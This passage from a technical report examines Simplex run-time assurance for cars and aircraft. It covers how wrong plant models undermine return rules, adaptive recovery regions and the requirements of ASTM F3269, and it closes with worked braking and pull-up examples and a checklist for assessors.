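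*Dynamic Simplex* (Luo, Ramakrishna and colleagues, 2023) treats the return as a planning problem for a self-driving car. Its planner uses *Monte Carlo tree search*, which simulates many possible futures and concentrates on the most promising ones. It looks ahead over the next three road segments, sampling future weather, traffic, sensor failures and monitor alarms from learned models. It scores each option higher for speed and lower for estimated collision likelihood and frequent switching. Separate rules forbid a return at intersections and roundabouts and during lane changes.

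With 500 simulated futures, a decision takes 0.94 seconds on average, which is acceptable because the recovery controller drives in the meantime. Luo and colleagues ran the system 30 times on each of four tracks in the CARLA driving simulator. When the sensors were working, the planner averaged fewer returns on every track than a rule that looked only one step ahead (2.4 versus 4.5 on the first track). Its median safety score was 1, the maximum, on all four tracks.

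Dynamic Simplex has no explicit plant equations, but it still depends on the real car responding as the simulated one did, because its speed and collision estimates come from a network trained on 164 hours of simulated driving. Its monitors detect blocked cameras and unfamiliar images, but they would not reveal worn brakes. Luo and colleagues acknowledge that the approach is "not verifiable". Given enough time, the search converges to the best decision, but only for the simulated process. The scoring also lets a gain in speed offset some risk of collision, which a recovery proof would not allow.

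### Why a safe state is not enough

Many return rules depend only on the state. The rule in *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (2025), for example, switches back "if the system is safe and stable". Such a rule can be sound after a software fault, because the plant still fits the model that defines the safe region. After a model alarm, the safe region is in doubt because the plant may no longer fit that model.

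Suppose a brake test reveals that the road is wet, and the car starts an emergency stop at 20 metres per second, 60 metres from an obstacle. When it has slowed to 10 metres per second, the gap is 20.5 metres. The dry-road formula gives 12.2 metres to spare, more than the one metre the car covers in a control period, so a rule based on the state returns control to the advanced controller. That controller holds 10 metres per second until the gap is 9.3 metres, where the dry-road threshold triggers another emergency stop. The car hits the obstacle at 5.8 metres per second. If the first stop had continued, the car would have stopped 8 metres before the obstacle.

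Requiring a small residual as well does not solve the problem. The residual stays at 2 metres per second squared during the stop, which correctly prevents an early return. Once the car stops, the residual drops to zero because there is no braking to measure. The rule then allows the car to drive off on the same wet road with the same wrong model. Mao and colleagues impose a minimum time between switches, but waiting provides no evidence about the brakes either.

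A sound rule has to replace the rejected model before it tests the state. The car could use the region for braking at 4 metres per second squared until another hard brake test supports a higher figure. Fisac and colleagues include a similar requirement in their rule, which returns control only if the state is inside the region and confidence in the model is above a set limit. New measurements can restore this confidence, as can moving to states where the model fits better. Their guarantee is probabilistic and depends on the statistical model of the error.

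The logic should also record why it switched. A switch without a residual alarm points to a software fault, and a state-based return may be acceptable once the fault has gone. After a residual alarm, a sensible default is to keep the recovery controller active until an engineer has inspected the plant. RSimplex does not specify a return rule.

### Enlarging the region during operation

A Simplex design called "adaptive" may not adapt to a changed plant. In *An adaptive, provable correct simplex architecture*, Maderbacher, Schupp and colleagues (2025) adapt the recovery region and the recovery controller to avoid unnecessary switches, but keep the plant model and the safety specification fixed.

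When the advanced controller proposes a command that would take the plant outside the known region, the software runs a reachability analysis from the new states. If the recovery controller can keep the plant safe from there, the software adds those states to the region. If it can't, the software searches for a patch, a short sequence of commands that brings the plant back into the region. Once reachability analysis verifies the patch, the software adds it to the recovery controller. In a small example with safety limits of −3 and 8, one extension enlarges the region from [−1, 2] to [−1, 4], and two patches then extend it to [−1, 8].

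Maderbacher and colleagues prove that both kinds of change keep the region safe, but the proofs rely on the fixed plant model. They tested the method on simulated water tanks and a simulated racing car. For the racing car, an extension took less than a second and an ordinary switching check took about 10 milliseconds. Repairing the controller over ten laps took 4 hours on one track and 18 hours on another, so they recommend repairing it in a simulator before deployment.

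The advanced controller regains control as soon as its next command passes the reachability check. The check requires no extra margin, and the two controllers alternated rapidly when the water tanks were nearly full. It also uses the same plant model, so it has the same weakness as other state-based rules.

If the model is wrong, enlarging the region can remove protection that existed by accident. Suppose the braking car starts with a cautious region that requires a gap of 60 metres at 20 metres per second. This gap is also safe on a wet road, although nobody planned for one. Each time the advanced controller asks to go closer, the software checks the request assuming braking of 6 metres per second squared and extends the region, eventually allowing a gap of 35.3 metres. Every extension is correct under the model, but those that allow a gap below 52 metres are unsafe on the wet road. An engineer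 who uses this method should suspend extensions when a model alarm sounds, and discard any that the revised model doesn't support.

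## Judging a design under ASTM F3269

Anyone assessing an aircraft with a recovery controller will probably have to use ASTM F3269, the industry standard for run-time assurance. It specifies which components a design needs and what each must do. It does not cover how to build the plant model, how accurate the model must be or how to detect that it is wrong, although designers can't meet several of the requirements without an accurate model.

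### Editions and standing with regulators

Two working groups of ASTM's unmanned aircraft committee produced the standard, the first in 2017 and the second in 2021. George Wilber of Boeing chaired the second. Its contributors included staff of the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the German Aerospace Center and the Air Force Research Laboratory, according to Nagarajan and colleagues. The committee approved the current edition, F3269-21, in July 2021 and published it that November. It was still the latest edition in May 2026, when ASTM (2026) listed it in the contents of the volume it belongs to.

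The 2017 edition of ASTM F3269 covered the flight behaviour of drones whose software is hard to predict. The 2021 edition covers any function, in hardware or software, that has not gone through accepted aviation assurance practices. It also allows a person to act as the advanced controller or the recovery controller, and adds a procedure for calculating where the system can protect the aircraft.

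A copy of ASTM's *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Flight Behavior of Unmanned Aircraft* (2021) with the changes marked shows that the old edition's definition of "recovery time" has been deleted. That definition included "vehicle dynamics", and manufacturers had to use the recovery time to set the switching threshold. Designers must still allow for the "time to perform recovery", which they can't calculate without a plant model, but the wording no longer makes this dependence explicit.

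F3269 has no legal force by itself. A regulator can accept an industry standard as a way of showing compliance with its rules, as the FAA did in August 2022 for an ASTM standard on the remote identification of drones. There appears to be no similar notice accepting F3269. According to PolicyRisk's *FAA Adopts Industry Standards to Smooth Small-Plane Certification* (2025), the FAA has also accepted a family of ASTM standards for small aeroplanes. An applicant in that category would need to check whether those standards refer to F3269.

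The position in Europe is similar. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) lists the industry standards it recognises for verifying drone designs in a table, *Formulation of means of compliance to Special Condition Light UAS*, which does not include F3269. EASA's *Means of Compliance with Light-UAS.2510 Equipment, Systems and Installation* (2024), which applies to medium-risk drones and excludes artificial intelligence, does not cite F3269 either.

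The FAA plans to use industry standards where they are suitable, according to its *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance*. It currently handles AI in avionics through issue papers tailored to each project. Ryan (2026) reported in *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule* that the US rule for routine drone flights beyond the operator's sight, an obvious setting for run-time assurance, was still under review on 3 December 2026. For now, applicants have to agree with the regulator on how much credit they get for using F3269.

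To comply, designers write requirements based on the standard into the specification of the Larger System, which is whatever contains the run-time assurance system. They then verify and validate those requirements using "acceptable engineering practices". Two designs can therefore both comply even if the evidence for their plant models is very different.

### Bounds, threshold and coverage

*Predefined Bounds* are the limits that keep the Larger System in a safe state. For the braking car, the bound is a gap of zero. Designers derive the *Safety Monitor Trigger Threshold* from the bounds, and the monitor selects a recovery function when the system crosses that threshold. For the car at 20 metres per second, the threshold is a gap of 35.3 metres, which depends on the assumed braking of 6 metres per second squared. The bounds and the threshold may change during operation, but designers have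 to decide how at design time.

ASTM uses "Recovery Region" for everything between the threshold and the bounds, where the recovery function is in control but may not succeed. A car 10 metres from the obstacle at 20 metres per second is in this region, although it would need to brake at twice the acceleration of gravity to stop in time. So far in this report, "recovery region" has meant the region where success is proved, which is closer to what ASTM calls Recovery Function Coverage.

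Designers calculate coverage in three steps. They list the points where they expect the system to operate. For each recovery function i, they find the set D(RFi) of points where they can assure at design time that it keeps the system safe or restores the lost function. For each monitor j, they find the set D(Mj) of points where they can assure that it detects misbehaviour. The coverage of the whole system is then

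D(RTA) = (D(RF1) ∪ D(RF2) ∪ …) ∩ (D(M1) ∪ D(M2) ∪ …)

where ∪ joins sets together and ∩ keeps only the points they share. A point is covered if at least one recovery function and at least one monitor work there. Nagarajan and colleagues explain that designers must fill any gap with a new monitor or recovery function, or forbid operation there.

Suppose the car's sensors can detect an obstacle 50 metres away. If the car brakes at 6 metres per second squared, it can stop in time from any speed up to 23.9 metres per second, so the designers set the edge of coverage at that speed. On a wet road, where the car brakes at only 4 metres per second squared, the true limit is 19.6 metres per second. A car travelling at 22 metres per second on the wet road is inside the calculated coverage, as the standard requires, but if an obstacle appears at 50 metres, the car hits it at 10 metres per second even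 if it brakes at once.

The formula would have revealed this if the designers had chosen different axes. They may express coverage in any dimensions they think appropriate, and Nagarajan and colleagues give speed, sensor range and control authority as examples. On a chart of speed against gap, a wet road doesn't put the car outside the covered area, because the chart has no axis for grip. If the designers add braking strength as a third axis and prove recovery down to 4 metres per second squared, a road that allows braking at only 3 metres per second squared is outside coverage, and the car may not operate there. For the aircraft, the extra axis could be the elevator's effectiveness.

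Adding the axis also means the monitors have to determine where the plant is on it, which is difficult for a car that hasn't braked yet. Even so, a design with an acknowledged gap in monitor coverage is better than one with an unwritten assumption about grip.

### Four ways an operation can go

ASTM describes four scenarios, which all start with the advanced controller in charge and the system inside the threshold. The table applies them to the car.

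| Scenario | What happens | Example |
|---|---|---|
| (a) | The system never crosses the threshold | At 20 m/s, the car stays more than 35.3 m from any obstacle |
| (b) | The recovery function takes over, the system returns inside the threshold, and the advanced controller resumes | The obstacle moves away while the car is braking |
| (c) | The recovery function keeps the system within the bounds, but control does not return | The car stops for an obstacle that stays where it is |
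| (d) | The recovery function can't keep the system within the bounds, and the run-time assurance system has failed | On the wet road, the car hits the obstacle at 11.5 m/s |

Any violation of the bounds counts as a failure of the run-time assurance system, whatever caused it. This strictness is useful because an applicant cannot blame a crash on the weather and still claim that the safety system worked.

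However, engineers can identify scenario (d) only afterwards. On the wet road, the car collides about 2.2 seconds after the switch. Until then, as with a car heading for scenario (c), the threshold has been crossed, the recovery function is in control and the bounds are intact. A residual monitor could tell the two scenarios apart about half a second into the braking, but the standard does not specifically require one.

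ASTM recommends estimating whether and when the system might leave the nominal region or fail, and using the estimates to set margins. On the wet road, the dry-road model would predict that the car will stop in time.

### Meeting the requirements with the wrong model

Each requirement has a code. "Shall" marks what is mandatory, and "should" marks a recommendation. The table lists the requirements that a wrong plant model affects most directly.

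| Code | The designer's obligation | Effect of the wet road |
|---|---|---|
| RTAS-003 | Quantify and address all timing, from sensor input to the end of the recovery | Braking from 20 m/s takes 5 s, not 3.3 s |
| RTAS-005, RTAS-006 | Calculate coverage and use the system only inside it | The calculated coverage includes speeds from which the car can't stop |
| RTAS-008 | Set a threshold that leaves enough room for the recovery | The threshold is 35.3 m when it should be 52 m |
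| RTAS-009 | Detect and handle failures of the RTA Components | None, because every component is working |
| RF-003 (recommended) | Have the recovery function report when it can't provide an output | None, because the brake controller can still send its command |
| RF-005 | Have the recovery function keep the RTA Output within the Predefined Bounds | The command is correct and the car still crashes |

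RTAS-009 applies only to the RTA Components, which are the Input Manager, the Safety Monitor, the switch and the recovery functions. It covers tyres, brakes and elevators only if the designer treats them as part of a recovery function. An assessor could argue that a recovery function unsuited to the changed plant has failed, but an applicant could reply that the function still meets its specification.

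RF-005 makes the recovery function responsible for holding the bounds. Read literally, it limits the command and not the car's motion, because ASTM defines the RTA Output as the output of the switch, which for the car is a brake command. RTAS-008 is wider, covering the output, the behaviour of the Larger System, or both. Assessors should insist on the wider meaning for RF-005 too, because a recovery controller could satisfy the narrow one by commanding full braking even if the car still hits the obstacle.

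SM-003 gives the designer a similar choice for the monitor, which can check the advanced controller's output, the switch's output, the behaviour of the Larger System, or any combination. A monitor that checks only commands does not observe the plant, but SM-004 still requires it to detect behaviour that indicates the system "will leave the Safe State". Predicting that takes a plant model, whether or not the designers have written it down.

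A recovery function can therefore be available, correctly coded and developed to the strictest level of assurance, and still be wrong for the plant. "Assured" means that enough evidence exists of an acceptable level of rigour, but a team can rigorously implement gains calculated for an undamaged aircraft. When a system has several recovery functions, SM-007 requires a priority scheme for choosing among those available, where "available" means operational and applicable. If the logic decides what is applicable from the state alone, it may choose a controller whose proof the damage has invalidated.

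Nagarajan and colleagues say that the working group deliberately concentrated on higher-level requirements and treated implementation methods as outside its scope. They refer readers to the 2013 Air Force study by Clark and colleagues for the mathematics of safe boundaries. Leaving out methods makes sense for a standard that has to cover sensor software and propulsion as well as flight control, but it means that compliance alone is weak evidence about the plant model.

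An assessor can best justify asking for evidence that the plant model is accurate under RTAS-005, which limits coverage to points where designers can assure *at design time* that the recovery function works. Designers can't honestly give that assurance without showing that their model describes the plant at those points. The text does not mention model validation, so this is an inference, and the assessor should agree on it with the applicant at the start of the project.

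A demonstration by Collins Aerospace, an avionics company, shows how heavily a design can depend on such data. *Run-Time Assurance Architecture for Learning-Enabled Systems* (Cofer, 2020) describes applying the 2017 edition to a neural network that estimates an aircraft's position on a runway or taxiway from camera images. Separate monitors use satellite positioning, conventional computer vision and inertial sensors. If the aircraft might stray, the system commands it to slow down or stop. The team used formal specifications to generate the logic that selects a monitor and chooses the response, along with proofs that the logic is correct.

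The inputs to this design include braking profiles for the aircraft. The proofs apply to the logic, so they would still hold if a wet runway made the profiles wrong. Cofer also questions whether engineers can define monitors and a backup that are easier to verify than the learned component. Even if they can, they still need evidence that the aircraft brakes as expected.

### When correct sensor data looks faulty

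The standard comes closest to requiring a plant model in its rules for the Input Manager, which validates data for the other components. IM-003 requires the Input Manager to perform *dynamic consistency checking* on all data, including data from already assured sources. This check compares independent measurements using what ASTM calls "known models of behavior".

The check works well when a sensor fails. But if the plant has changed, the known model is wrong, and correct readings may fail the check. In the earlier example of the tail-heavy aircraft, the gyroscope correctly measures a nearly steady pitch rate, while the plant model predicts a falling one. An Input Manager that relies on the model would classify the gyroscope as faulty.

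Replacing rejected readings with the model's predictions can make matters worse. After one second of full braking on the wet road, the car is travelling at 16 metres per second and needs 32 metres to stop. The predicted speed is 14 metres per second, for which the logic calculates a stopping distance of 16.3 metres. The residual is zero because the system now compares the model with itself. Discarding the readings instead avoids the false figure but leaves the recovery function without feedback, since RF-001 allows it to accept only assured data from the Input Manager.

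Voting among sensors can fail in the same way. If the car brakes on ice and its wheels lock, the four wheel-speed sensors correctly read zero while a radar correctly measures a closing speed of 20 metres per second. The model that relates them, in which a car moves as fast as its wheels turn, no longer holds. A simple majority vote accepts the zero reading by four to one, and the logic calculates a stopping distance of zero while the car is still sliding.

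ASTM's examples of the check are much less strict than its definition suggests. They include confirming that a compass heading is between 0 and 360 degrees or that a message arrived without transmission errors. A check limited to such tests will rarely reject good data after the plant is damaged, but it won't reveal the damage either, because it doesn't compare the plant with a model.

A better arrangement separates two kinds of model. The first covers relationships that hold for any aircraft, damaged or not. For example, with the wings level, the pitch angle must change at the measured pitch rate. A reading that breaks such a rule is probably faulty. The second covers relationships that describe a particular aircraft in a particular condition, such as how fast the nose drops for a given elevator angle. If the readings from two gyroscopes match each other and the changing pitch angle but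 not the plant model, the plant has probably changed. The Input Manager should then pass on the readings and raise a model alarm. The standard allows this, since the Input Manager may mark doubtful data instead of dropping it, and IM-006 requires it to send quality information with everything it outputs.

### Ground collision avoidance as an example

An appendix to F3269 applies the architecture to a ground collision avoidance system like the one that saved the unconscious F-16 pilot in 2016. The pilot is again the unassured function. ASTM notes that a pilot's licence is evidence of competence but doesn't fully address how people behave when disoriented or incapacitated. The system returns control to the pilot when the aircraft is no longer heading towards nearby terrain.

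The threshold here is the lowest height at which the pull-up can begin, and it depends directly on the aircraft's performance. If the aircraft keeps a constant speed v and pulls up with a constant load factor n, which is lift divided by weight, the height it loses in levelling out from a dive at angle γ is

(v²/g) × ln((n − cos γ)/(n − 1))

where g is the acceleration of gravity and ln is the natural logarithm. At 200 metres per second in a 45-degree dive, a pull-up at a load factor of 5 uses 288 metres. Suppose it takes another second to detect the danger, roll the wings level and start the pull-up. The aircraft descends 141 metres in that time, so the threshold is about 430 metres.

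If the aircraft is 25 per cent heavier than the model assumes and its wings are already producing maximum lift, the load factor drops to 4 and the recovery needs 521 metres. An aircraft that starts the recovery at 430 metres reaches the ground still descending at 21 degrees, even though its software is working correctly. Thin air on a hot day at a high airfield reduces lift and has a similar effect.

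Designers can set the threshold for the heaviest permitted load. A light aircraft then pulls up about 90 metres higher than it needs to, which matters to pilots who have to fly low. ASTM recommends choosing a threshold with an acceptable false alarm rate, so this margin is negotiable. Alternatively, the threshold can change with the aircraft's current weight and speed. This avoids most of the needless recoveries, but it relies on an accurate weight. For thresholds that change in operation, the standard advises considering an extra safety margin because the calculation may be imprecise.

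Engineers have adapted the idea behind the F-16's Auto GCAS to light aircraft and drones. The examples in the appendix "do not reflect any one specific implementation", so an assessor can't use them to learn how the F-16 system allows for weight, weapons carried or altitude. The 2016 rescue shows that the system's margins were sufficient for that aircraft on that flight. When a manufacturer moves the software to a different aircraft, the assessor needs a new performance model and new flight data, however good the F-16's record is.

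Two other examples written for the appendices depend on the plant model in different ways. Nagarajan and colleagues describe a cargo drone from the German Aerospace Center that ends its flight if it leaves a permitted area. The designers need to know how far the drone could travel on its way down, but its recovery function doesn't have to keep a damaged aircraft flying.

In the other example, the unassured component is a neural network that learns the difference between the aircraft model used in the design and the aircraft's actual motion. After damage, it may be the only part of the software with an up-to-date model, but the assured components are not allowed to rely on it directly. The recovery function is a human safety pilot, who, unlike a fixed-gain controller, can also adapt.

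### A checklist for assessors

These questions go beyond the text of F3269. Where a requirement supports a question, its code is given so the assessor can cite it.

1. **Which version of the plant model did the designers use?** The recovery gains, coverage and threshold should all come from the same version, and it should match the machine as built (RTAS-005, RTAS-008). F3269 is meant to make it easier to upgrade the advanced controller after certification. But the upgraded part may be hardware, and if it adds weight or changes an actuator, the recovery proof needs checking again even though nobody has altered the recovery function.

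2. **Over what range has someone compared the model with the real machine?** Ask for the speeds, angles, loads and surfaces in the test data, and lay them over the coverage chart. Any coverage outside that range is extrapolation and needs a separate argument (RTAS-005, RTAS-006).

3. **How large an error does the design allow for?** The answer should be a number in physical units, such as braking down to 4 metres per second squared or an elevator with at least 60 per cent of its normal effect. "The model is conservative" is not an answer. Ask where the number came from, and whether it includes damage or only normal variation. Then recalculate the threshold at the worst value (RTAS-008).

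4. **What evidence comes from the recovery itself?** Ask for measurements of full braking from top speed on a wet surface, or of pull-ups at maximum weight, starting as close to the threshold as the test team can safely go (RTAS-003, RF-005). If some conditions are too dangerous to test, the applicant should say which, and what supports the model there.

5. **Have the testers injected faults into the plant?** In the Collins Aerospace demonstration, engineers trained the neural network only on morning images and then ran it in the afternoon. A test like this checks whether the monitor detects a bad advanced controller, but not whether the recovery works on a changed plant. The applicant should also weaken the brakes, shift the load and slow the actuators while leaving the recovery software alone. At least one test should combine a plant fault with healthy sensors, to find out whether the Input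 Manager rejects their data (IM-003).

6. **What happens after a residual alarm?** The applicant should be able to state the largest model error that each recovery function's proof covers, what the logic does beyond it, and who or what must approve a return to the advanced controller (SM-005, SM-007). If the design has no residual monitor, ask what else would reveal a wrong model before scenario (d) does.

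7. **Who reviews the recoveries that happen in service?** Under the 2017 edition, repeated recoveries in one mission could indicate a poor advanced controller. They can also mean that the plant moves differently from the model. Each record should include the predicted and measured recovery, because a recovery that succeeds with much less room than predicted is a warning about the next one.
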